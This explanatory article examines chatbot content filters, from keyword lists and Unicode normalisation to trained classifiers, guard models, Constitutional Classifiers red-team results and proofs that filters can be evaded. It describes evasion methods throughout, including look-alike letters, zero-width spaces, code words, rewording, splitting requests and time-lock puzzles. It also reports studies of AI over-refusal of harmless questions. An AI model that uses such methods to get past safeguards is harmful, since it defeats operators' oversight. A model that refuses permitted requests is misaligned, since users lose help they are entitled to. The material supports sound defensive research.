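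Some harmless answers have to include a sensitive word. When the researchers asked Qwen "Who is the leader of China?", it sent the browser a short, factual answer naming Xi Jinping and then replaced it with a warning about inappropriate content. DeepSeek withdrew its answer to the same question in at least four of the five runs in every language. The Chinese government wants the Tiananmen question blocked, but it is unlikely that any rule was meant to hide the head of state's name. The filters probably look for the name in order to catch criticism, and block other answers that contain it as well.

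Ablove and colleagues call their results a snapshot, and all five services have changed since then. They also studied only overt blocks, not the refusals and slanted answers that come from a model's training.

The later paper *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) ran into some of the same sensitivities, though it was not designed to test them. It had AI models play a guessing game in which one model asks yes-or-no questions to identify a Wikipedia paragraph. The longest prompts contained 1,024 paragraphs. Z.ai, a provider hosted in China, rejected every prompt of that length, and Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, refused seven of eight games. The error messages did not identify which part of the prompt caused the refusal.

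The researchers tested smaller and smaller sets of paragraphs and traced the blocking to three, one each about a class of Taiwanese frigates, a Chinese intellectual purged under Mao and a Hong Kong activist. They couldn't establish that keywords were responsible. Z.ai accepted the paragraph about the activist after they deleted a sentence about his detention, but that sentence also mentioned prostitution, so either subject could have been the trigger. Moonshot's filter sometimes gave different results for the same prompt, which a plain word list can't do.

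Whatever the mechanism, the case shows that a low error rate per paragraph can become a high one for long prompts. If three paragraphs in 1,024 contain a trigger, a prompt of ten random paragraphs has about a 3% chance of including one, and a prompt of 512 has about a 78% chance. A word list that causes little trouble with short questions may therefore be unusable once customers paste in long documents.

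### Why operators keep their lists

Keyword lists are easy to set up and fast to run. A programmer can build one in an afternoon without training examples or a model, and a standard algorithm can search a message for thousands of entries in a single pass. Speed matters most for answers, because chatbots display them as they generate them. Lists are also predictable. The same text always gets the same verdict, and the operator can see which entry caused a block and delete it without affecting the other entries. Retraining a classifier to fix one mistake may alter its verdicts on many other messages.

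Keyword lists are also easy to show to a regulator. China's national standard for generative AI services, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect in November 2025. It tells providers to use "keywords, classification models, and other means" to check what users type, and assessors look for such mechanisms in a company's technical documents. For models that run on a user's own device, it names keyword libraries as a way to review the output. An appendix on safety assessments suggests a library of at least 10,000 entries, with a minimum number for each of 17 risks and updates at least weekly.

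Baidu, Alibaba's cloud company and DeepSeek helped draft the standard. An earlier document from the same standards committee, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), already had a section on keyword libraries.

An assessor can easily confirm that a library has 10,000 entries and that someone updated it last week, but can't learn much about its errors from either fact. At 576 spellings per word, 10,000 entries would cover only 17 three-letter words. The standard includes a separate check for excessive caution, under which a model should refuse no more than 5% of a set of questions it ought to answer, including some about China's political system. If assessors counted filter blocks as refusals, a service that withdrew the name of the country's leader might lose marks.

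Chinese companies have a further reason to keep adding words. Batke and Edelson explain that the government gives companies no complete list, so they write their own and may block whatever seems close to being banned. Missing banned content can bring official penalties, while blocking too much mainly annoys users, though a platform that annoys too many of them loses business. To reduce over-blocking, platforms send some matches to human reviewers instead of removing them automatically. One worker said that front-line reviewers check more than 10,000 items a day. Over an eight-hour shift, that leaves less than three seconds for each item, which is too short to consider context.

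### Where a list is the right tool

A keyword list works well when its target has one distinctive name and nobody has a reason to disguise it. For example, *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026) tested whether fake web pages can get AI systems to recommend products that don't exist. The researchers invented Chinese brand names and searched for them in the models' answers by substring matching. When the models had seen no fake pages, the check gave a false positive in 0.3% of 1,680 cases.

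All the mistakes came from two names whose characters also occur in ordinary phrases, such as one about a sunrise over a sea of clouds. The researchers had already flagged both by comparing their 80 short name prefixes with a Chinese dictionary and a list of real brands. Before adding an entry, any operator could similarly check it against a dictionary and a month of ordinary messages, and read what it would have blocked. The error rate was low largely because the researchers could invent the names, which the furniture shop can't do with "cot".

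Serial numbers, account numbers and known scam addresses are similarly distinctive. If the shop replaced "cot" with the recalled cot's model number, customers could ask about other cots and about delivery to Scotland, and the filter would reliably detect when the chatbot named the dangerous product in its own answers. But when applied to questions, it would still block a parent who copies the model number from the recall notice to ask for a refund, because the number doesn't show why the parent is asking.

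## Undoing altered spelling before the check

Normalisation means rewriting a message in a standard form before the filter checks it. The furniture shop can turn most of the 576 spellings of "cot" back into "cot" and keep its single entry, instead of listing them all. The simplest step is to make everything lower case, so that "COT" and "CoT" both become "cot". Each further step undoes one kind of alteration, but nearly all of them also damage some harmless text.

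### Characters that look alike

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, contains many versions of the same letter. To a computer, "ｃｏｔ" in wide letters and "ⓒⓞⓣ" in circles are different strings from "cot". Unicode's compatibility forms replace such variants with ordinary characters, so both become "cot". They also remove formatting that affects meaning, so "1¼-inch bolt" becomes "11/4-inch bolt". The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) therefore warns that these forms "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text".

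A user can also put an invisible zero-width space between the "c" and the "o". Deleting invisible characters repairs the word and does almost no harm to English text, but some languages need them. In one Persian example from the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025), the same letters mean "a letter" with an invisible non-joiner and "names" without it. Sinhala needs an invisible joiner to write "Sri Lanka" properly, and many emoji are several symbols linked by joiners. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026), a study of hidden instructions to AI models, therefore recommends removing specific suspicious sequences instead of every zero-width character.

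Neither step helps with letters from other alphabets. The Cyrillic "с" looks like the Latin "c", but it is a separate letter. The Unicode Consortium publishes a table of such look-alikes with its Technical Standard 39. The standard's procedure splits accented letters into letter and accent, deletes invisible characters, replaces each remaining character with its prototype from the table, and splits accents again. The result is called a skeleton, and two strings are "confusable" if their skeletons are identical. "Cot" with a Cyrillic "с" has the same skeleton as plain "cot", so the filter can catch it by comparing skeletons.

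A skeleton is only useful for comparison. It can mix alphabets, and the Consortium says that nobody should use it to normalise identifiers such as usernames. The order of the steps also matters, because some mappings in the table conflict with the compatibility forms. The developer paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, counted 31 such conflicts among about 6,565 mappings. For example, the compatibility forms turn the old-fashioned long s (ſ) into an "s", while the table turns it into the similar-looking "f".

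The look-alike table also creates false matches. In phrases like "several hundred euros", the Russian word for "hundred" is "сот", which in capitals (СОТ) looks identical to "COT". A filter can reduce this problem by applying the table only to words that mix alphabets. This avoids false matches for most Russian customers, but the table still applies to the brand name "Toys-Я-Us", and the filter misses an all-Cyrillic "СОТ" in an English sentence.

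Many filters also remove accents, so that "cöt" matches. This turns "cột", the Vietnamese word for a post or column, into "cot", so a Vietnamese customer asking about bedposts would get the same block as the parent. Someone who writes plain English will rarely run into these errors, so an operator that tests only on English messages won't find them.

### Digits, gaps and extra letters

The look-alike table lists visual resemblances, but people also substitute characters by convention, such as "7" for "t", so the shop needs a separate map for digits and symbols. Checking for mixed alphabets doesn't help here, because digits are used with every alphabet. A map from "0" to "o" turns "c0t" into "cot", but it also turns the part number "C0T" into the same word. If the map also turns "1" into "l", the "100" in a budget of 100 pounds becomes "loo". The shop can prevent the second mistake by not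 converting words made only of digits, but the part number contains letters, so it still matches "cot".

Users also separate letters with spaces or punctuation, as in "c o t" or "c.o.t". Deleting all spaces and punctuation catches both, but it also removes the word boundaries that whole-word matching relies on. The filter then has to search for "cot" anywhere in one long string, so it also matches "disco today" and "art deco table". The second false match is worse for a furniture shop. A safer rule joins only runs of single letters. It turns "c o t" into "cot" and leaves "deco table" unchanged, but it misses "c ot".

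Repeated letters are easier to undo. Shortening every run to one letter turns "coooot" into "cot", but it also changes "coot", a water bird that might appear on a cushion. English words almost never contain three identical letters in a row, so a filter can limit the rule to runs of three or more. The list entries have to go through the same steps as the messages. Otherwise, a filter that shortens every run would change a customer's "mattress" to "matres", which wouldn't match the entry for "mattress".

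### Correcting the spelling

Ordinary misspellings need a different method, based on edit distance. The edit distance between two words is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. "Cott" is one edit from "cot", but so are "coat", "cost", "not" and "got". If the filter blocked every word within one edit of "cot", a customer couldn't ask how much a coat would cost.

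Spelling correctors usually leave dictionary words alone and replace other words with the most likely correction, which isn't always the word on the filter's list. If the listed word is "cot", the misspelling "cott" is one edit from both "cot" and "cost". "Cost" is much more common, so a corrector that goes by frequency may choose it and hide the match. Respelling by sound causes more trouble. "Kott" sounds like "cot" but is two edits away, and *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022) points out that correctors often consider only words within a fixed edit distance.

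In *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2023) tested four spelling correctors on real respellings from social media. The correctors restored between 58% and 76% of them, but words altered only by odd capitals, which lower-casing would fix, raise these totals. Google's corrector, the best overall, restored 75% of words with missing letters but only 32% of words with special characters. The open-source pyspellchecker restored 48% of words with missing letters and 81% of those with special characters. Replacing digits and symbols with the letters they stand for before running the corrector would therefore probably help Google's more than pyspellchecker.

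### What normalisation gains

Trained classifiers also need altered characters corrected before the check. *Toxicity Detection towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations* (2024) tested several detectors of abusive text and reports that their accuracy fell by 10 to 45 percentage points, depending on the detector and the alteration. On text with look-alike letters, OpenAI's moderation filter was right 51% of the time.

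The clearest recent measurement of how much normalisation helps comes from a related problem, detecting AI-written text. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector set to wrongly flag no more than 1% of human writing. A version trained only on normalised text caught 11% of AI texts with look-alike letters and 1% of those with zero-width spaces. Training on the raw text, alterations included, raised these figures to 86% and 74%. Also normalising each text just before the check raised both to 97%, the same as for unaltered text.

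An operator should therefore normalise messages when it checks them but leave the training examples as they are. Normalising the training data turned many altered examples into exact copies of the clean ones, which left the detector fewer altered examples to learn from. Of the 12 kinds of alteration tested, including paraphrase, normalising at the check helped much only with look-alike characters and zero-width spaces. It made no measurable difference on texts without such characters. The study covered only English, so it can't show how the same step would affect Vietnamese or Persian.

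### Checking both versions

The usual way to limit errors from normalisation is to check the original and the normalised text separately. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends these "dual-view checks", along with an alert when normalisation removes hidden characters and a log of everything it drops or changes. The filter's operator can then consider which step produced a match when judging it.

| Message | Match in the original | Match after normalisation | Weight of the match |
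|---|---|---|---|
| "Which cot should I buy?" | Yes | Yes | As strong as the list itself |
| The same, with an invisible space inside "cot" | No | Yes | Fairly strong, since few English speakers type one by accident |
| "Which c0t should I buy?" | No | Yes | Moderate, since part numbers mix digits and letters |
| "Do you stock part C0T?" | No | Yes | Moderate, for the same reason |
| "Do you have an art deco table?" | No | Yes, if the filter deletes spaces | Very weak |

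The two "c0t" messages produce the same match and differ only in the surrounding words. A weak match is therefore a better reason to examine a message closely than to block it. The chatbot should receive the original message, so that a Persian customer's words reach it intact even if the copy used for the check is garbled.

Normalisation makes a filter more consistent but doesn't correct a bad rule. Once the shop normalises messages, the parent who got through by typing "c0t" is blocked again.

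### When the model can read what the filter can't

Spellings like "c0t" get an answer only because the model can decipher more than the filter, since its training data contained many typing errors and respellings. The same gap can exist when the filter is a classifier. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes a filter and a model that receive the same input, but the filter is typically a light classifier or makes only a few calls to a model, while the main model can run a long chain of computation.

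*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some language models, people can easily write harmful requests that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones. The theorem doesn't show that the shop's chatbot is one of these models, and an operator can undo "c0t" with one line of code. But it does rule out a general guarantee that an efficient filter can protect any model, however capable.

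*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) describes a search for characters that students could read in an exam question but AI models couldn't. The popular models recognised most look-alikes but failed on some, including a version of the digit 7 that people read easily. Such characters matter less for a chatbot's filter, which only has to recognise disguised words that the model can read. If the model can't read the word either, it can't answer the question, and the workaround fails even without the filter.

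### A language model as the decoder

One way to keep up is to have a language model translate the message into plain wording before the check. Fillies and Paschke tested this in 2024 by giving OpenAI's GPT-4 the algospeak terms they had sorted into types. GPT-4 restored 79.4% of the terms, including all 17 with altered characters, such as "auti$m". It did worst on emoji, at about 60%. When the researchers added an example sentence for each term it had got wrong, the overall rate rose to 98.5%.

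A working filter would probably do worse. The prompts specified what kind of alteration to expect, and the researchers had refined them on the same terms they tested, until more than half the answers of each type were right. They also gave GPT-4 the altered word, whereas a filter first has to detect that a word is altered. Many of the terms had been in the news, so GPT-4 may have learned them in training. In one case it didn't display its answer, presumably because of its own content rules, which is a problem for a decoder that has to name forbidden words.

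Newer results from Korean are less encouraging. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) built a test from the ways Koreans disguise online reviews and other posts, such as swapping similar sounds, shuffling syllables and mixing alphabets. Each sentence combined two to four kinds of disguise. The first score measured how closely the characters in a restored sentence matched the original, with 100 as a perfect match. Three native speakers averaged 82 on a sample of 500 sentences. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 53 after seeing five examples, and a small Qwen2.5 model scored 36 even after special training. This score can understate how much a model understood, because a correct paraphrase also loses points. On a second measure, which compares meaning, GPT-4.1 scored 87 and the native speakers 96.

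Lee and colleagues also trained classifiers on disguised text, without a decoder. One multilingual classifier trained on ordinary examples scored 95 out of 100 on ordinary Korean but 54 on disguised Korean. Training on disguised examples raised the disguised score to 90 without lowering the ordinary one. For an operator that already knows the common disguises, this may take less computation than a decoder, which adds a model call to every message. A decoder may also find hidden words where there are none.

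Answers may also need decoding. If a customer asks the chatbot to write "boat" wherever it means "cot", an output filter that reads only the answer can't detect the substitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, includes a prompt that asks a language model to read the user's request and write instructions for turning a disguised answer back into plain text.

### How far a user can alter a message

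*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, by Fillies, Ronald Robertson and Jeffrey Hancock, tries to measure the Majority Understandable Modulation point, the amount of alteration beyond which most readers no longer understand a disguised message. It models the share of readers who understand a message as a falling S-shaped curve, 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β))), where d is the amount of alteration, α sets how steeply understanding falls, and β is the amount of alteration at which half the readers still understand. Averaging β over many messages gives the overall limit.

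The researchers wrote 20 short sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and made 700 altered versions by changing between one and five important words in each, using the seven types of algospeak from the 2024 study. In separate tasks, seven AI models then judged whether each sentence was misinformation and restored the altered words. No people took part, so the "readers" in the results are all language models.

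Replacing characters barely disguised the sentences. GPT-4o-mini still flagged over 80% of those with five respelt words, and it could restore most of the words. Code words, meaning ordinary words with a secret sense, were far better at avoiding detection. About two to four of them, depending on the model, were enough to get half the sentences through. But the models lost the meaning even sooner. All seven failed to restore most code words by the time a sentence contained one or two, before their detection had dropped by half. Getting a code word past the filter is therefore of little use if the model behind it has no other clue to the meaning.

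Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast each missed half the sentences once three or four words were disguised as other real words, such as "coat" for "cot". Yet each model could still restore most of the words when asked to. A filter built on one of these models might therefore do better if it decoded the message before judging it.

The exact thresholds may be unreliable. The paper gives GPT-4o-mini two different detection thresholds for code words, 2.7 and 3.7. Two unrelated models, from Mistral and Qwen, have understanding thresholds that match to four decimal places for five of the seven types, which looks like a mistake. The curve for respelt characters fits so badly that two models have understanding thresholds below zero. The broad contrast between respelling and code words is more reliable, at least for English sentences on this one subject.

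So the limit exists for AI readers, but a chatbot's user can move it by explaining the code. If a customer writes "I'll call it a boat from now on", the chatbot can understand what "boat" means in later messages, but a filter that checks those messages one at a time will find only questions about boats. The filter needs access to the earlier messages and the chatbot's skill at reading them.

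## Judging what a message means instead of how it is worded

The furniture shop could replace its word list with a filter that estimates what a message is about. The shop could train a classifier on messages that people have labelled, or give a language model a written rule and ask whether a message breaks it.

### Learning the rule from examples

To train a classifier, the shop would collect a few thousand customer messages and have staff mark each one "block" or "allow". Most modern classifiers start from a language model already trained on a great deal of text. The model turns each message into a long list of numbers, and expressions that people use in similar ways get similar numbers. "Baby's bed" is therefore close to "cot", while "apricot" is among other colours and fruits, even though it contains the same three letters. Further training adjusts the model until messages marked "block"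 score close to 1 and the others close to 0. A new message gets a high score if it resembles the blocked examples, and the filter blocks it if the score is above the operator's threshold.

A classifier can also treat two questions about cots differently. If staff mark "Which cot should I buy?" for blocking and "How do I return the recalled cot?" as allowed, it can learn to block requests for buying advice. But if staff follow the manager's broad rule and mark every message about cots for blocking, the parent will no longer get through by writing "baby's bed" instead.

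*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built an early classifier for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Examples were hard to find because violations were rare. Only 0.04% of sampled user prompts, or about four in 10,000, involved self-harm. The team therefore used the current classifier to select prompts that it scored as likely violations or could not classify with confidence. People labeled these along with some random prompts, and the team used the labels to retrain the classifier. Selecting prompts this way found up to 22 times as many violations as random sampling.

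Some of the labels were wrong. To find the mistakes, the team split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and had it score the other. Where a model disagreed with the labels, a person checked a sample, and if more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled, people relabelled all the disputed examples. The finished classifier gives each category its own score. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, which Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) use in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, instead rates a text as safe, low, medium or high in each category.

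### Giving a model the rule itself

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a classifier trained on labelled examples has to infer the rule from what the blocked ones have in common, and must be retrained if the rule changes. The two gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take a written policy along with the message, write out their reasoning and give a verdict. The shop's policy could be "Block requests for advice on choosing a cot, whatever the customer calls it. Allow questions about returns and the recall." If the manager later wants staff to handle returns too, the filter can be changed by editing one sentence of the policy.

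The written reasoning helps the operator check a verdict. *ConsisGuard* (2026) describes a filter that must produce a rationale connecting the policy to its decision, because a label alone doesn't show whether the model applied the policy correctly. But OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including rules that aren't in the policy.

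In OpenAI's own test, each model applied several policies to a text at once and scored a point only if every verdict was right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did this for 46% of texts, and GPT-5, a much bigger general model, for 43%. The measure is harsh because errors add up across policies. If there were five policies and errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right for only about 47% of texts. Still, OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can be more accurate than a model that reasons from the policy.

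Reasoning is also slow. *LPG* (2026) found that filters that write out their reasoning were more than ten times slower than the alternative it proposes. *SingGuard* (2026) reduces the delay by giving a safe or unsafe label immediately and checking the policy rule by rule only when the model is unsure. OpenAI similarly runs small classifiers first and sends only the relevant content to its reasoning model.

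A model that can read a policy may still flag text the policy allows because its training taught it to treat such text as offensive. Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, gave more than 20 language models four sets of rules for the same 2,000 texts. The rules for shopping reviews banned all insults, while the rules for live chat at a video game tournament allowed most of them. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had a precision of 0.72 under the shopping rules, meaning that 72% of the violations it reported were real. Under the tournament rules its precision was 0.51. The researchers suspect that offensive-sounding words influenced the model more than the written permission did. Part of the drop may also come from the looser rules themselves, because they leave fewer real violations to find, so the same number of mistaken reports makes up a larger share of all reports.

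Longer reasoning did not reliably help either. When the Chinese model DeepSeek-v3.1 reasoned before answering, its score for applying the four sets of rules rose from 0.60 to 0.65, but its average score across the categories for finding every violation in a text fell from 0.57 to 0.47. It also took about seven times as long.

### Why rephrasing still works

A classifier learns whatever distinguishes the blocked examples from the allowed ones, which may include wording that has nothing to do with harm. An early version of OpenAI's classifier scored the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence, presumably because such phrases had often appeared in hateful examples. The team added 69,000 artificial sentences that applied the same insults to groups of people and to objects such as a "black blanket". Neither the insult nor the group's name alone was then enough to predict the label,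 so the classifier had to learn the combination. Its accuracy on hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect.

The shop could do the same with "Which cot should I buy?", "Which lamp should I buy?" and "How do I return my cot?". If it marks only the first for blocking, neither "cot" nor "buy" predicts the label by itself.

Accidental associations cause filters to miss harmful messages as well as block harmless ones. Guard models are classifiers built to screen a chatbot's requests and answers. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that several guard models treated certain stock phrases as a sign of safety. In two widely used training datasets, those phrases appeared almost only in answers labelled harmless. Two guard models trained on a wider variety of harmless answers relied on the phrases much less.

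Ordinary rewording can also change a filter's verdict. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, used a small language model to reword chatbot answers and check that the meaning stayed the same. They scored the versions with six guard models from Meta, IBM and Google. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41. Both sentences decline to answer, but the second contains the word "unsafe".

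Depending on the guard, between 36% and 75% of the answers it had confidently scored as unsafe were scored as safe in at least one rewording. Of the answers it had confidently scored as safe, at most 0.8% were scored as unsafe in any rewording. Counting an answer if even one rewording changes the verdict is a fair measure here, because someone who keeps trying needs only one wording that works. The study is weaker evidence here because it tested answers instead of user requests, and because the small model that checked the rewordings may have accepted some that were milder than the original.

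Pinneri and Louizos tried training each guard to give every version of an answer the same score. This cut the average rate of changed verdicts for Meta's larger Llama Guard model from 45% to 25% and slightly raised its accuracy on a separate test. The benefit carried over only partly to styles missing from the training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. In those styles, Llama Guard changed its verdict less often on confidently unsafe answers but more often on confidently safe ones.

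A chatbot's trained refusals also depend on how closely a request resembles its training examples. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) took harmful requests from a training set and removed only the harmful part. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. Before refusal training, a version of Meta's Llama 3 refused about 4% of these cleaned-up requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them, and it still refused 96% when the researchers reworded them loosely. When training gave most of the weight to ordinary helpful examples, it refused 71% of the cleaned-up requests and 45% of the loose rewordings. The further a request moved from the wording of the training examples, the less likely the model was to refuse it. This would also help explain why a harmful request in unfamiliar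 wording can get an answer.

Training data contains fewer examples of some languages and formats than others. On a general knowledge test, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model answered 84% of questions correctly in French but only 60% in Yoruba. The test didn't involve filtering, but a model that understands less of a message has less information for judging it.

Long conversations cause trouble even in English. OpenAI's chat model gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe answers to every request about non-violent wrongdoing in the company's standard test. In a newer test built from longer conversations that resemble real use, it did so only 69% of the time. OpenAI designed the newer test to be harder in other ways too, so the drop isn't due to length alone. At the furniture shop, a customer might mention an eight-month-old son, ask about delivery times, and then write "What would you put him in at night?"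 The last message asks for advice about a cot, but a filter can only recognize this by connecting it to the first message.

### Harmless questions that sound dangerous

Researchers measure how often a model refuses harmless requests by asking it questions that only sound dangerous. *AOR-Bench* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to "kill" a Python process, meaning how to stop a running program. Refusing that question is over-refusal, the trained model's equivalent of over-blocking. The standard early test was XSTest, from 2024. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes it as having 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe questions. The unsafe questions matter because a model that never refuses anything would get a perfect score on the safe ones. A later test, OR-Bench, has many more questions, including a set of especially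 hard ones.

Newer studies use these questions to find out what causes over-refusal and how to reduce it. Xue and colleagues tested their version of Llama 3, whose refusals had been removed earlier, on OR-Bench's hard set and on Sorry-Bench, a collection of harmful requests.

| Training | Harmless but dangerous-sounding questions refused | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 86% |
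| Refusals plus about 22,000 general helpful examples | 99.9% | 1% |
| Refusals plus 248 harmless examples made from the harmful ones | 59% | 8% |

The model trained with general examples even refused 96% of a set of school maths problems, while the one trained with matched examples refused 1%. A few harmless examples close to the forbidden subject reduced needless refusals far more than thousands about something else, but the model trained on them also missed more forbidden requests. The exact rates are weak evidence about commercial chatbots, because the models were small and the researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". That search is itself a keyword filter and would miss an unusually worded refusal.

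An operator can also try to correct over-refusal through the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before the user's message. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses two terms from signal detection theory, bias (the general tendency to refuse) and discriminability (the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones). A common measure of discriminability is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of harmful requests refused, F is the share of harmless requests refused, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve.

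Suppose a chatbot refuses 90% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones. Its d′, which measures how well it tells the two apart, is about 2.1. The operator adds "be safety-first", and the rates rise to 97% and 40%. The d′ is still about 2.1, so the instruction has only made the chatbot more cautious. A test needs both kinds of request, because the harmful ones alone would make the change look like an improvement.

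*AOR-Bench* extends the idea to audio. A spoken sentence may seem threatening until the background noise shows that the setting is legitimate, and a model that ignores the background will refuse needlessly. But every test of this kind consists of questions chosen to provoke refusals. A model that refuses half of them may refuse very few ordinary requests, so an operator also has to measure refusals on real traffic.

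### Turning written rules into training data

Anthropic measured both in *Constitutional Classifiers*, which combines written rules with trained classifiers. The rules, which the company calls a constitution, list forbidden categories, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry. A language model without refusal training writes many requests and answers for each category. Other programs translate them, paraphrase them and apply known kinds of jailbreak, so the examples cover wordings nobody would have collected by hand. The developers add ordinary harmless text and train two classifiers on the result. One checks the user's request, and the other rescores the chatbot's answer after every token and can stop it partway through.

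Anthropic offered rewards of up to $15,000 to people who could get a prototype to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. The most successful attempts mainly used innocent-sounding rewordings or drew out very long answers. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which was too much for practical use.

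The team then expanded the list of permitted subjects, adjusted the thresholds and trained an improved version that covered only chemical weapons. In an automated test, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against the model's own refusals and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers added. In 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The extra refusals disproportionately affected people asking about chemistry. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. When the same methods were applied to the wider set of weapons rules, they wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

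The successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), evaluates each answer together with the request that produced it. In the shop, that would let the filter connect an answer about a "boat" with the customer's earlier message that "boat" means "cot". The final version saves computation by starting with a probe, a very small classifier that uses numbers the chatbot's model has already calculated while writing its answer. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The paper compares four systems and counts an attack as serious if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

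| System | Computing cost, older design = 100 | Serious attacks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate checks on request and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

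The cost saving is large and clear, but the security gain is less certain because the counts are so small. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up between three and four serious attacks on average, and chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also protected different models, and the questions and rewards changed partway through. Skilled testers outside the reward programme found a way to get consistent answers from the third system, though this took a lot of effort and automated tools.

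The paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% rate from 2025, but the older design refused only 0.073% of requests in the paper's rerun, so most of the apparent improvement came from something other than the new design. A 0.05% rate is one request in 2,000, and some of those requests presumably deserved to be blocked, so the rate of over-blocking is lower still. A chemistry teacher may well be refused more often than average, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did.

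### What no filter can guarantee

Filters would still miss some forbidden content however much training data a company produced. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts from Rice's theorem, which states that no single procedure can examine every possible program and always decide correctly whether its behaviour has some property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A filter that has to decide whether a piece of code would do something forbidden faces the same problem. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, but virus scanners have struggled with a similar task for decades.

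Their other proof does cover messages of limited length. It assumes that a user can agree on any reversible code with the model, that the model can apply the code correctly, and that the filter sees only the answer and doesn't know the code. It also assumes that an answer forbidden in plain words is still forbidden in code if the user can decode it. Under these conditions, any innocent-looking answer could be a forbidden one in code. For example, "The blue boat is the sturdiest" might be about a boat or, in code, about a cot. The filter can therefore apply its rule consistently only by blocking every answer or allowing every answer. The assumption that the filter sees only the answer doesn't hold for Anthropic's newer design, which also reads the request.

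Users can also combine harmless answers into something forbidden. Someone who wants to sell a recalled cot could ask for a second-hand advert template in one chat, a description of painted pine in another and advice on pricing used furniture in a third. No answer mentions a cot, but the seller can combine them into an advert for one. Glukhov and colleagues argue that a filter can't prevent this in general, because it has no information about what the user will do with each part. They also point out that their argument is limited by the user's need to know how the parts fit together. The chatbot has contributed little if that is the difficult step.

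Some researchers conclude that companies should treat this as a computer security problem, and control who can use a system and what the system can access. A company could also restrict a chatbot to requests and answers that it has approved in advance. That restriction would remove most of what makes a language model useful, but a shop that only needs its chatbot to explain returns and opening hours might accept it.

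Ball and colleagues proved their theorem about filters weaker than the model using time-lock puzzles. The puzzle's creator can seal a message quickly, but anyone else has to work through a long series of steps to open it. In the version they use, the solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by n, the product of two prime numbers. The result is r^(2^t) mod n.

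With r = 2, n = 33 and t = 10, the solver starts with 2 and squares ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 33 each time. The results are 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4 and 16, so the answer is 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 33 is 3 × 11 and can use this to skip the repeated squaring. The exponent 2¹⁰ is 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, so the answer is 2⁴, or 16. With enormous primes, nobody else can find this shortcut, and the maker can choose t so that the chatbot has time to solve the puzzle but the filter doesn't. In the proof, an attacker hides a harmful request inside such a puzzle and disguises the puzzle as an ordinary message.

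The proof requires that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, that the filter runs much faster than the model, and that the filter has no access to the model's internal workings. The model also has to look for hidden puzzles and solve them, which Ball and colleagues admit is contrived. They prove a similar result for filters that check answers, even filters with more computing power than the model, but only where the harm in an answer is hard to recognise. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain kinds of client.

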